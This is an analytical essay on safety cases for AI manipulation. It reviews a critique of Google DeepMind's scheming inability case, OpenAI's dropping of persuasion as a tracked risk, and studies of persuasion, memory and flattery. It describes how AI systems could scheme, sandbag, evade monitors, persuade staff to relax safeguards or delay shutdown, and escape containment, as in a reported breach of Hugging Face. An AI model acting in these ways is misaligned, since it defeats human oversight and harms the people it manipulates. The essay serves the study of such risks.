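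Working alone, each reviewer first read the case and wrote down concerns. The team then checked the case's scope and logic, drew a model of the system, worked out routes to severe harm and weighed the test results. Finally, they wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the developer has not justified its conclusion. To offset the developer's bias toward its own case, they set out to show that the system was unsafe. Google DeepMind clarified what its main claim meant before the project began and had the chance to comment on a draft. Otherwise the reviewers relied on published documents.

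Barrett and colleagues praised the case as clearer than most public safety arguments, but could not establish what it covered. Its main claim was that "AI model X in deployment Y" could not cause severe harm even if misaligned. They could not tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also its scaffolds, long-term memory, tools and guardrails. They also could not find out how autonomous the system was, how many copies were running or what would happen when the company updated the model.

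The setting was just as unclear. "Internal deployment" might mean use within Google DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Gmail. Phuong and colleagues expected the case to hold for the model's immediate successors within four months, but did not tie this period to any measurable condition. Barrett and colleagues thought the period needed more justification because developers try to improve abilities such as planning and situational awareness, which make products more useful. An argument that relies on a model lacking these abilities would therefore stop holding as the company improved its products.

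### How tools and accumulated context weaken the tests

To interpret the claim, Barrett and colleagues drew their own model of a deployed system with eleven components. These include the people who assign and review its work, the software that assembles the language model's input, a memory, a gateway to tools, safety monitors and the language model itself. They say Google DeepMind's evaluations tested only the language model.

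One of their counter-cases is that the evaluations cannot support the claim of inability. The tests did not rule out sandbagging, and the tasks varied little, with nine of the eleven on situational awareness requiring the model to change a configuration file. Another reason is the system's configuration. A deployed system can learn about its surroundings from its prompts, retrieved documents, tool results and memory. An agent at a company might learn one day who approves code changes, and a week later which server keeps no logs. In a single-session test with an empty memory, it would know neither.

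Tools could also supply some of the stealth. A system might read a file, call a service and change a setting. Each step would look harmless to a monitor, but together they could give the system access that nobody meant to grant. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the deployment could provide part of both abilities, so a model might need less ability of its own than the case assumed. They judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show the behaviours tested, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities that matter in deployment.

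The reviewers base this counter-case on how such systems work and did not test it, for example by giving a model memory to see whether its situational awareness improved. They also overstate the isolation of the tests in places. By their own description, the situational awareness tasks ran the model as an agent on a Linux computer, where it could edit files and sometimes read its own code. The tests therefore included some tools but left out memory across sessions and much of the surrounding organisation. Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used its case to decide on a release or meant it as research, so they judged it by the stricter standards that suit a release. They say the gaps reflect the state of the field and are not specific to one company.

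Their recommendations address each of the gaps in scope. A developer should supply a system model that shows whether the case covers the base model, the model with its scaffold, or the whole system, including memory, tools, monitors and human overseers. The developer should describe the environment, including who has access, which tasks and how much autonomy are allowed, which tools and networks the system can reach, and how people can intervene. The developer should also state how long the case is valid and what would invalidate it sooner, such as a model update, a jump in ability or a change in the scope of deployment. These limits should be measurable, and the developer should monitor the system in use for signs that it has crossed them.

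Google DeepMind does not appear to have published a reply. By the reviewers' account, Phuong and colleagues had anticipated part of the criticism, acknowledging that better scaffolding, sandbagging or a model's awareness of being tested could mean their results were too low. Barrett and colleagues object that the company neither estimated the remaining risk nor explained why it was acceptable.

### From scheming to manipulation

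The criticism about scope applies to manipulation with little change, so a developer who reports that a model can't manipulate people has to say what "model" means. The indirect evidence that Dassanayake and colleagues propose also includes situational awareness, which Barrett and colleagues argue can build up through memory.

The scheming case also involves manipulation. One of its five stealth tasks measured whether a model could sway a person's decision without the person noticing. Barrett and colleagues report that models in Google DeepMind's tests succeeded 35% to 56% of the time, but think the task measured persuasion more than stealth. They also warn that a system might persuade an employee to grant it privileges, relax a safeguard or delay a shutdown, which would undermine the human oversight that the scheming case relies on.

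Other findings carry over less well. Phuong and colleagues relied on indirect evidence, whereas Akbulut and colleagues tested influence on people directly, so much of the reviewers' criticism of proxy tasks does not apply to their work.

Tools may also matter less for manipulation than for sabotage. A scheming model needs access to a company's code to sabotage it, but a model can manipulate Ruth with text alone. Much of its ability to manipulate may therefore show in a chat without tools, which favours the model-level view. However, none of the eleven components in the reviewers' diagram would represent the trust that Ruth may build up over three months. A system model for manipulation would have to include the people the AI talks to and the length of the relationship.

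The scheming case also concerned a company's own use of its model, where the company sets the permissions. A claim about one deployed system is less reassuring about a swindler, who chooses his own configuration.

### The objection about the next product

Suppose the company publishes a well-scoped claim in March that its assistant, which has no memory, cannot manipulate customers to a dangerous degree. In June it adds memory, and the claim no longer covers the product. The company could write a new claim then and another in September when it adds email, but each would describe a product it was about to replace. It could also avoid hard questions by keeping every claim narrow. A claim about the model's weights at least stays relevant from one product to the next.

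Holders of the system view regard the need to rewrite a safety case as normal. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that industries such as nuclear power maintain a safety case from early development until the system is retired. They criticise work on AI safety cases for concentrating on the moment of release. Barrett and colleagues warn that a case without a way to keep it current "degrades silently" as the system and its surroundings change. On this view, the June claim is necessary because the March evidence never covered memory, and a claim about the weights would only have hidden that gap.

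In July 2024 a faulty configuration update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Barrett and colleagues use the incident to argue that evidence about one version of a product doesn't guarantee anything about the next unless the company controls and tests its changes. They therefore want assurance about the organisation as well as the product. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) likewise recommends that auditors look beyond single systems to a company's internal deployment, information security and safety decisions. If auditors can show that a company reliably reassesses a product before adding a feature like memory, they have some assurance about its future products.

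The amount of work this approach requires remains a serious problem. The review of the scheming case took four person-months for one round, without any new tests. If Ruth's assistant changed every month and each change needed a review of that size, four people would have to work on reviews full time, not counting any new studies on people. Sharkey and colleagues would reduce the work by matching the depth of an audit to the capabilities and affordances involved. A company could also reuse its evidence about the weights and test only what a new feature adds. But someone has to judge in advance whether a change is small enough for a light review, and a company eager to launch has a reason to judge that most changes are small.

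## The view that manipulation safety should not rest on inability

A developer could assume that its model can manipulate people and rely on safeguards, usage rules and monitoring to prevent harm, which would avoid repeated tests of inability. OpenAI came close to this position in April 2025, when it removed persuasion from the severe risks it tracks. In more recent experiments, AI systems persuaded people better than human experts, which makes inability harder to claim.

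### The case for relying on safeguards

Ruth wants an assistant that explains things clearly, answers her objections and knows the relevant facts. The same skills make it persuasive, and the company could not train them away without ruining the product. A household finance assistant doesn't need to be able to design a pathogen, but it can hardly do its job without being able to make a good case. If every good assistant is persuasive, the claim that an assistant cannot manipulate people will fail sooner or later, and the company will need other defences anyway.

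Testing also cannot easily show that a model lacks an ability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out how the company handles severe risks, treats any one-time test as a lower bound on what a model might do in real use, because prompting methods and supporting software keep improving.

Safeguards can use information that no test before release provides, such as the pattern of requests from one account or what happens to customers in their third month. A developer that relies on safeguards replaces its inability argument with what Clymer and colleagues call a control argument. If it also trains the model to refuse manipulative requests, it adds what they call a trustworthiness argument.

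### OpenAI's removal of persuasion

The first version of OpenAI's framework, most of which dates to December 2023, graded four categories of risk from low to critical: persuasion, cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), OpenAI's recent models had already risen to medium on persuasion. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI had promised not to release any model above medium risk, so releasing a model rated one level higher on persuasion would have broken that promise.

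The second version dropped the promise and the persuasion category together. OpenAI now tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria:

- Plausible: there is a causal path from the AI capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could reach the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
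- Net new: nobody could have produced the outcome at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly undo it.

OpenAI concluded that persuasion does not fit its criteria, but did not go through them one by one. Its explanation relies mostly on severity. Even widespread fraud might not be severe enough, since a million customers who each lost $100,000 would together lose $100 billion. It is easier to dispute that persuasion fails the other criteria. Propaganda and swindling existed before 2021, but cheap conversations with millions of people at once did not, and elections are hard to rerun. OpenAI also argued that many problems with AI persuasion need solutions at the level of society.

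In place of the category, OpenAI pointed to its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, which prohibits using its products to manipulate political views. OpenAI also bans using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigates misuse, including covert campaigns to sway public opinion. It said it would keep studying how persuasive its models are and how they affect users' emotional well-being. Both explicit prohibitions concern politics, so neither covers a sales pitch to Ruth for a bad fund. The Model Spec is also weak evidence for a safety case, because OpenAI describes it as partly a target and does not claim its models already follow it perfectly.

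OpenAI created a second tier in its framework, called Research Categories, for capabilities that need more study before it can track them. One of these categories, long-range autonomy, includes successful social engineering, or tricking people into giving up access or information. OpenAI therefore still studies manipulation as a step in another attack, such as a cyberattack, but no longer has a category for manipulation as the harm itself.

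Critics objected to both omissions. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that he was "definitely not okay with" dropping persuasion, which was no longer even a Research Category. He had considered it one of the best parts of the first version, and something similar frameworks at other companies lacked. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post, found the new structure more sensible but objected that the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance, which makes them a weak commitment. That criticism applies directly to persuasion, where OpenAI now relies on safeguards alone.

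### After the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The next month, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI cited the break-in and the possibility that its coming model, Astra, had reached the critical level for cyberattacks. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* lists changes that include stronger monitoring and earlier safeguards during development, but none that concern persuasion.

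On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 update as the company's framework, and OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version by early December. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described layers of protection for each stage from training to release and said the company had begun using safety cases. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), after release OpenAI's investigators look for cyber misuse, biological misuse, attempts to copy a model through its outputs, and misaligned behaviour. The list does not include persuasion, though OpenAI may still investigate influence campaigns under its other policies.

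The revision most relevant to manipulation was to the Model Spec. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI reorganised the document in October 2026 around five values, including human agency, meaning that models should help users make their own decisions and pursue their own goals. OpenAI acknowledged that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new text.

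OpenAI's position was not unusual in 2025. Mowshowitz's remark implies that other large developers' comparable frameworks also left out persuasion, and OpenAI says Meta's framework informed its five criteria. Google DeepMind did the opposite later that year, when it added its manipulation level. The best public evidence on Anthropic concerns which requests its Claude models refuse. Public tests of persuasiveness have included xAI's Grok.

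### Evidence that the ability already exists

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, ran four preregistered experiments in which 6,923 people held 18,978 conversations. The AI persuaders were six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

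In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics. On average, the AI systems moved people about 13 points further than the control chat did.

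| Human persuaders | Number of persuaders | Effect compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI's lead over the coached debaters comes from their experiment alone, while the other leads use an average across three experiments. The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics themselves, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coached debaters also practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. Even so, no individual human did better than the AI average.

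The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Claude raised 21.3 pence more per person than the control chat, and the canvassers raised 6.6 pence more.

These results weaken a common assumption behind inability claims, that a skilled human could do at least as well as the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues tested models against a stronger baseline than the information cards Akbulut and colleagues used, and the models still outperformed it.

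An inability claim concerns a specified harm at a dangerous level, whereas the experiments measured persuasion in general. The AI was prompted to supply information. People tended to change their minds more when a conversation contained more checkable factual claims, and the accuracy of those claims made little difference. Participants could barely tell when a persuader was making things up. A swindler could therefore gain as much from invented facts as from true ones, but the experiments did not measure how often people would hand over their savings.

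### One conversation and three months

The typical policy conversation had six exchanges and lasted 14 minutes. The AI persuader had only its prompt and the current chat, and the published design mentions no tools or memory of earlier conversations. Some participants returned for more sessions, but each session within an experiment covered a different issue.

In September 2026, the researchers contacted participants again. Among respondents from the policy experiments, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. A single chat with a strong persuader therefore has only a small lasting effect, and someone who wanted to steer Ruth for months would have to keep talking to her.

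But her assistant talks to her every day, which might renew the effect before it fades or make her tired of the same arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect. They also point out that all their persuaders were strangers, and that people may respond more strongly to someone they already know and trust. After three months the assistant might have that advantage, but so would Ruth's daughter, who could argue against the assistant.

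In one condition of the study, the researchers changed the AI's configuration so that it wrote messages about as long as the debaters' and waited about as long before replying. Average messages fell from 294 words to 55, and the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Nobody retrained the models for this condition, so limits on length and speed, which a company can set or lift in the product, reduced their influence by about four points. Even with these limits, the AI was as persuasive as a coached debater, so the result supports the system-level view only in part.

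### Ability and willingness

A model that can persuade people may still refuse to try. FAR.AI, a research organisation, tests for this with its Attempt-to-Persuade Eval, which asks a model to talk someone into a view and records whether it tries. The topics range from harmless preferences to terrorist recruitment. The researchers do not measure whether models succeed on the extreme topics, because testing such arguments on people would be unethical.

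Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, repeated the test in February on three newer models. On plainly harmful topics, such as violence and child abuse, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 almost never complied. Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request, up from 35% for its predecessor. On conspiracy theories and arguments for undermining human control of AI, GPT-5.1 and Claude refused only 15–20% of the time.

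The near-zero rates are the best evidence for relying on safeguards, since they show that training can make a capable model refuse. Anthropic's models show how much willingness and ability can differ. Opus 4.5 refused the extreme requests, while its successor, Opus 4.6, was the most consistently persuasive model in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

Refusal works best when the harm is clear from the request. A model could score zero on FAR.AI's extreme topics and still write the swindler's friendly letter to Ruth.

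Kowal and colleagues also found that Gemini 3 Pro attempted to persuade people on plainly harmful topics about 90% of the time when set to reason briefly, and about 25% when set to reason at length. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 stayed near zero at both settings. A developer that tested Gemini only at the higher setting would have greatly overestimated how well the safeguard worked for customers who chose the lower one.

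### How strong the safeguards must be

The change in Gemini's behaviour suggests that safeguards may not remove the problem of scope, because they are part of a configuration too. Monitoring works only where the company can see the conversations, and a usage rule binds only those who accept it. OpenAI chooses safeguards separately for each deployment, and one claim it accepts for a misaligned model is that the system design denies the model the output channels it would need to cause harm. If the company gave Ruth's assistant the ability to send messages, that claim would need new evidence, just as an inability claim would.

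A developer also needs some measure of ability to know how strong its safeguards must be. Let S again be the success rate, here without safeguards, and a the share of attempts that get past them. If the safeguards are equally likely to stop successful and unsuccessful attempts, the remaining success rate is a × S, so the developer needs

a < τ / S.

With the threshold τ at 0.1%, the safeguards must stop more than half of all attempts if S is 0.2%, and more than 98% if S is 5%. A filter that stops 90% is enough only in the first case. OpenAI's rules likewise have its safety advisers weigh the measured capability level when they decide whether safeguards suffice, but the framework no longer provides such a level for persuasion.

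A defender of the safeguards view can reply that the developer should assume a high S. OpenAI similarly lets testers replace a test result with a conservative upper bound when a model may be underperforming on purpose. If the company assumed that every attempt on Ruth would succeed, its safeguards would have to stop 99.9% of attempts. No filter is likely to manage that for letters that look honest, but other protections do not depend on recognising manipulation. The company could delay any large transfer for three days, or ask Ruth to name a relative who must confirm it. These measures limit the damage however persuasive the assistant is, provided that Ruth makes the transfer through the company's product.

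The company could also measure harm directly by tracking what customers do with their money and how many later regret it. This would capture the effect of Ruth's growing trust. However, it detects harm only after some customers have suffered it, and skilfully misled customers may not complain. It would also miss a swindler who runs another developer's model.

The argument against relying on inability is therefore stronger than the argument against measuring ability. A developer can accept that its model is persuasive, build its safety case on safeguards, and still test each new model to learn how strong those safeguards need to be. OpenAI could have kept persuasion as a Research Category, which would have committed it to developing such tests without making releases depend on the results.

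## Whether memory and repeated contact increase influence

If the company gives Ruth's assistant a memory and she talks to it every day for three months, its influence on her could grow far beyond what a one-hour test would measure, or it could hardly change. The model-level view holds only if a safety margin can cover that growth. Researchers have mostly studied personal information, stored memories and long periods of contact in separate experiments, some of them with simulated people.

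### Personal information in one conversation

Without building a memory, researchers can put personal details into a model's prompt and test whether they make it more persuasive.

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 900 people held ten-minute online debates on American social and political issues, such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person argued an assigned side against either another participant or OpenAI's GPT-4. In half of the conditions, the opponent received six facts from a survey the person had filled in: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

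The odds that people moved towards their opponent's side were 81% higher against GPT-4 with the six facts than against a human without them. Human opponents who received the facts did no better than those who did not. The comparison that matters for memory is between GPT-4 with and without the facts. The paper first reported that the facts gave GPT-4 a significant advantage, but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) withdrew that claim because of a calculation error. The corrected odds are 48.7% higher with the facts, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.9% lower to 127.6% higher, so the facts may have had no effect or may have doubled the odds. Each version of GPT-4 took part in only 150 debates, too few to tell which.

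*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports seven experiments, with 1,788 people in total, on advertisements and political appeals that people read without replying. OpenAI's models wrote messages for a type of person, such as an iPhone advertisement for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic", and the researchers checked whether people with that trait responded better to them. Of the 33 effects tested, 30 pointed in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant. In one experiment, telling some participants that an AI had written the advertisements to suit particular personalities made no detectable difference.

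Most of these experiments compared messages that suited a person with messages that suited someone else, so a gap could mean that the matching messages worked better than usual or that the others worked worse. The last experiment compared personalised advertisements with generic ones, which avoided this problem. It also came closest to testing a stored memory, because the researchers invited back people whose personalities they had measured six to nine months earlier. ChatGPT then used each person's most distinctive trait to write a new advertisement. People who first saw a personalised advertisement for a weekend in Rome said they would pay $117 more for the trip than people who first saw a generic one. For a pair of trainers, the difference was $5 and could have been due to chance.

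Matz and colleagues originally planned to give ChatGPT each person's full personality profile, but dropped the idea because the model wrote one sentence for each trait instead of combining them into a single appeal. How much a memory helps therefore depends partly on the skill of the model using it, as the model-level view would predict. A memory feature could also become more dangerous when the company switches to a better model, even if the feature itself stays the same.

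Other experiments found much less. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found that political messages GPT-4 had tailored to people's demographic attributes were no more persuasive than its untailored ones. Using more attributes, or different ones, did not change the result. Teeny and Matz replied that this did not prove that AI cannot make personalised persuasion more effective. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agreed and said they expected later models or other methods to show an advantage.

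The largest experiments did find one, but it was small. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom talk with one of 19 models, each of which tried to move them on one of 707 political issues. The researchers used personal information in three ways:

- They put the participant's starting opinion, and the participant's own explanation of it, into the model's prompt.
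- They trained models further on conversations that came with this information and nine other facts, such as age, gender and party.
- They trained a second model to choose, from at least twelve possible replies, the one most likely to persuade that particular person.

Averaged over all three, personal information added 0.43 points on a 100-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). No method added more than one point in any experiment. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points, and telling them to focus on facts and evidence raised this to 10.6. Personal information thus increased influence by roughly 5%, while the change in the system prompt increased it by 27%. On this evidence, a company that reopens its safety case when it adds memory has at least as much reason to do so when it changes the system prompt.

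### Why a memory may do more than a list of facts

A product's memory could be more useful to a persuader than the personal information in these experiments. The researchers chose most of the facts in advance and collected the same ones from everybody, whereas a memory stores whatever Ruth happens to mention. A salesman would learn more about how to approach her from the fact that her husband used to handle the money than from her age.

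The model could also learn a lot during the conversation. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, people exchanged an average of seven turns with the model about a single issue. Their reasons would often have come up anyway, so putting them into the prompt may have added little. A memory would add most when it held something the person would not have mentioned that day. It could also show the model which arguments Ruth had already rejected, information that no survey contains.

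The effect of tailoring may also depend on the subject. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the best case for a political position may appeal to most people for the same reasons, so tailoring it achieves little. A decision about savings depends more on a person's income, family and fears. Matz and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their own results, which is that a weekend in Rome leaves more room for personal appeals than a pair of trainers.

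Memory might not use up a wide safety margin even if its average effect were somewhat larger than that of these facts. Suppose resistance to a bad investment follows a bell curve and the assistant succeeds with the least resistant 0.1% of customers. To succeed with 2%, the level the company considered dangerous in the earlier example, it would have to shift everyone by about one standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. If the standard deviation is 25 points on a 100-point scale, a shift of 0.43 points would raise the success rate to only about 0.106%.

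That calculation assumes that a change of opinion is a step towards harm and that personal information moves everyone equally. The average would also be 0.43 points if one person in a hundred moved by 43 points and nobody else moved. A developer who wants to rely on the small average would have to check that the effect on people like Ruth is not large.

### How memory changes the conversations

A tester who writes a page of notes about Ruth has to guess what the product's memory would contain after three months. Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026), in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, studied how these memories build up. In their main experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 played users based on 300 profiles from an American census survey, each with 24 attributes such as age, income, health insurance and household size. The simulated users asked a support assistant for help in 80 separate sessions. The researchers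 repeated the simulation with four different models as the assistant.

After each session, the assistant's model wrote a summary and added it to a record. The assistant could read this record during later conversations in only one of the two conditions. After every fifth session, the model tried to infer the user's attributes from the whole record. Since both conditions kept a record, any difference between them came from what the users and the assistant had said.

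After 80 sessions, the models correctly inferred 59.3% of the attributes with memory and 53.3% without it. These are averages over the four models, with less weight given to attributes that overlap, such as personal and household income. The gap generally widened over the sessions. Earlier in the run, the models could be less accurate with memory than without it, because conversations with memory were shorter and users said less in them. With one model, this lasted for up to about half of the run. A tester who stopped after ten sessions might have concluded that memory protected people's privacy.

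The gap came mainly from the assistant bringing up earlier conversations. With memory, 38% of its replies carried forward something from a previous session. Suppose Ruth mentions in week two that she now cooks for one. In week five the assistant suggests a budget for someone who lives alone, Ruth does not object, and the summary records as fact that she lives alone, though she had only hinted at it. When Kaneko and colleagues edited such mentions out of the assistant's replies, users disclosed less in later sessions. The reduction was about twice what the effect on the next message would predict, so each mention also made later mentions more likely.

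The simulated users could not easily stop this. They often left the assistant's wrong guesses uncorrected, and it then recorded and repeated them. In runs that barred users from stating their attributes, those without health insurance or citizenship declined to discuss the subject more often than others did. After a refusal, the model's next inference tended towards the sensitive answer. People may likewise reveal a loss or a debt by avoiding the subject.

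Kaneko and colleagues also ran a small pilot with eight real people, who each held 30 sessions about matters in their own lives. The researchers switched the assistant's memory on or off every five sessions and asked participants not to state any of eight personal attributes. Counting only the first time the model correctly inferred each of a participant's attributes, 31 inferences came in sessions with memory and seven in sessions without it. The model made more of these inferences with memory on for every participant, and for seven of the eight it correctly inferred at least one attribute that they did not remember stating.

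The pilot comes close to the comparison needed to resolve the dispute, because the same people talked to the same model with memory on and off. However, it measured what the model could learn about them, not whether it could influence them. The small gains from personal details on political issues suggest that better information does not guarantee more influence. A tester could also give the model a complete profile by hand, but that would not reproduce how an assistant affects Ruth when it keeps mentioning her life. She might find it attentive or unsettling.

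A claim about "the assistant with memory" would also need to specify the memory's design and the instructions the model was given. When Kaneko and colleagues instructed two of the models not to state or presume personal attributes unless the user raised them, correct inferences fell to about the level without memory, while most of the improvement in reply quality remained. When they tried other memory designs, the gap was smallest for one that retrieved only the relevant parts of the record. The weights did not change in any of these comparisons.

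### Memory and flattery

Stored memories can also make a model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to side with users at the expense of accuracy. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this using 200 sets of AI-written memories, with an average of about ten memories per set. Each set came with a question that called for a neutral answer, and some memories recorded a belief or self-image of the imaginary user. Ruth's memories, for example, might record that she is certain property never loses value, and the question might be how to divide up her savings. Another AI model judged whether the answer deferred to the belief.

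The median failure rate among 18 models was 97.8%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had the lowest rate, 59%, and three models failed on every question. A second set of 200 questions tested whether memories from one part of a user's life affected answers about another part where they were not relevant, as when Ruth's bereavement influences an answer about fund fees. The median failure rate on these questions was 53%, with a range of 4% to 91%.

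These rates are much higher than a typical user would encounter. Pulipaka and colleagues searched for the memories and questions most likely to cause failures, and they counted a question as failed if any one of three answers went wrong. When they counted only one answer per question, GPT-5.2 failed 36% of the flattery questions. No real users took part, although people checked every item and some of the scores.

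A control experiment better shows what memory adds. When the researchers gave five of the models the flattery questions without any memories, the average failure rate was only about 30%. Even that may be too high, because the judge could still see the memories and may have penalised answers that agreed with them by coincidence. When the researchers swapped in memories from a different imaginary user, failure rates fell to between 6% and 42%. The rise in flattery therefore came mostly from what the memories contained.

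The design of the memory again had a large effect. When the software in one test passed on only memories that closely matched the question, the average rate of flattery fell from 88% to 14%, but the models failed to use helpful memories properly in 97% of cases, up from 20%. Few companies would choose such a strict setting, since it makes the memory almost useless. A company that tested its assistant at the strict setting and released it at a looser one could greatly underestimate how often the released version flatters users.

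Flattery does not by itself steer people towards anyone's goal. An assistant that agrees with Ruth about property strengthens the view she already has. Flattery is most dangerous when she already leans towards what a swindler wants, for example a risky fund, and the assistant encourages her. It may also earn trust that a later manipulative message could exploit, but PersistBench did not measure this.

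### The arithmetic of ninety contacts

An assistant without any memory would still have ninety opportunities to influence Ruth in ninety days. If each contact has the same chance q of causing the harm, and no contact affects any other, then the chance of harm over n contacts is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

With q at 0.1% and n at 90, this gives the 8.6% mentioned earlier, or one customer in twelve.

The contacts are unlikely to be independent, so the 8.6% estimate could be too high or too low. Some people may be consistently easier to influence than others, which would make it too high. Suppose that 1% of customers have a 10% chance of harm at each contact and that everyone else has none. The average chance per contact is still 0.1%, but after ninety contacts nearly all of the susceptible customers have come to harm, so the total is about 1%. Any lasting difference of this kind brings the total below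 8.6%, because many of the contacts are with people the assistant cannot influence.

Repeated contact can also change how a person responds. If Ruth's trust grows so that her chance of harm rises by a fiftieth with each conversation, it starts at 0.1% and reaches almost 0.6% by the ninetieth. Her chance of being harmed at least once over the ninety conversations is then about 22%. If she grows wary or bored, so that the chance falls by a fiftieth each time, the total is about 4%.

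| Assumption about the ninety contacts | Chance of harm at the first contact | Chance of harm over ninety contacts |
|---|---|---|
| Every contact is independent | 0.1% | 8.6% |
| Only 1% of people are susceptible | 0.1% on average | 1.0% |
| The chance grows by 2% with each contact | 0.1% | 22% |
| The chance shrinks by 2% with each contact | 0.1% | 4.1% |

A study in which each participant has one conversation cannot distinguish between these cases, because the chance at first contact is the same in all of them. Testing more people would make the 0.1% figure more precise but leave the three-month total as uncertain as before.

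The formula also assumes that the assistant makes a fresh attempt at every contact. A misaligned model that plans ahead could be helpful for 89 days and make its only attempt on day 90. The earlier contacts would then matter only through their effect on Ruth's trust. If they made her twenty times as likely to go along with a bad proposal, a 0.1% chance would become 2%, eliminating the margin in the earlier example.

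### Evidence from weeks of use

How much influence builds up over repeated conversations depends partly on how quickly the effect of each one fades. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 36% to 42% of the effect of a chat with GPT-4o remained after a month. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, about 15% remained after five to ten months.

Suppose Ruth chats with an AI every day, and each chat moves her by ten points, about what GPT-4o achieved in 2025. Suppose also that the effect fades steadily, so that 40% is left after thirty days. If every chat added the full ten points, the total after three months would exceed 300 points on a 100-point scale. Later conversations on the same subject must therefore add less than the first. Experiments with a single chat cannot show whether the additions stop after the second conversation or the twentieth.

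One of the longer trials followed 981 people for four weeks, during which they exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot, or about eleven per person per day. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, describes the experiment. The researchers varied whether people used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and whether the conversations were personal, non-personal or open-ended. A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), gives the team's preregistered questions, which concerned loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

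Compared with open-ended conversations, personal ones slightly increased loneliness but tended to lower emotional dependence. Among heavy users, non-personal conversations were associated with greater dependence, so an assistant for household finances might foster dependence even though few people would think of it as a companion.

People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, whatever the type of conversation. But the researchers did not vary the amount of use, so lonely people may have talked to the chatbot more. In an exploratory analysis, people who trusted the chatbot more tended to be more dependent on it. That finding fits the worry about Ruth, but it doesn't show whether trust caused the dependence or dependence caused the trust.

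This trial compared different kinds of chatbot use and measured attachment, mood and habits. The researchers did not ask the chatbots to move people towards a belief or a purchase. Emotional dependence might make Ruth easier to steer, or it might only mean that she asks the assistant about everything, including matters on which it gives her good advice. A safety case that cited the trial as evidence of dangerous influence, or of its absence, would go beyond what the researchers studied.

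Long studies also need a good comparison group. In a seven-day study, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) found that people felt less lonely after each daily session with a chatbot. Loneliness also fell over the week in the control condition, and the paper suggests that participants may have experienced the daily check-ins as caring. Without that comparison, the researchers would have attributed some of the effect of being in the study to the chatbot. Researchers could make the same mistake in a trial of manipulation over several weeks, for instance if participants grew more willing to take financial risks because they were asked about investments every day.

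### The comparison that would settle the question

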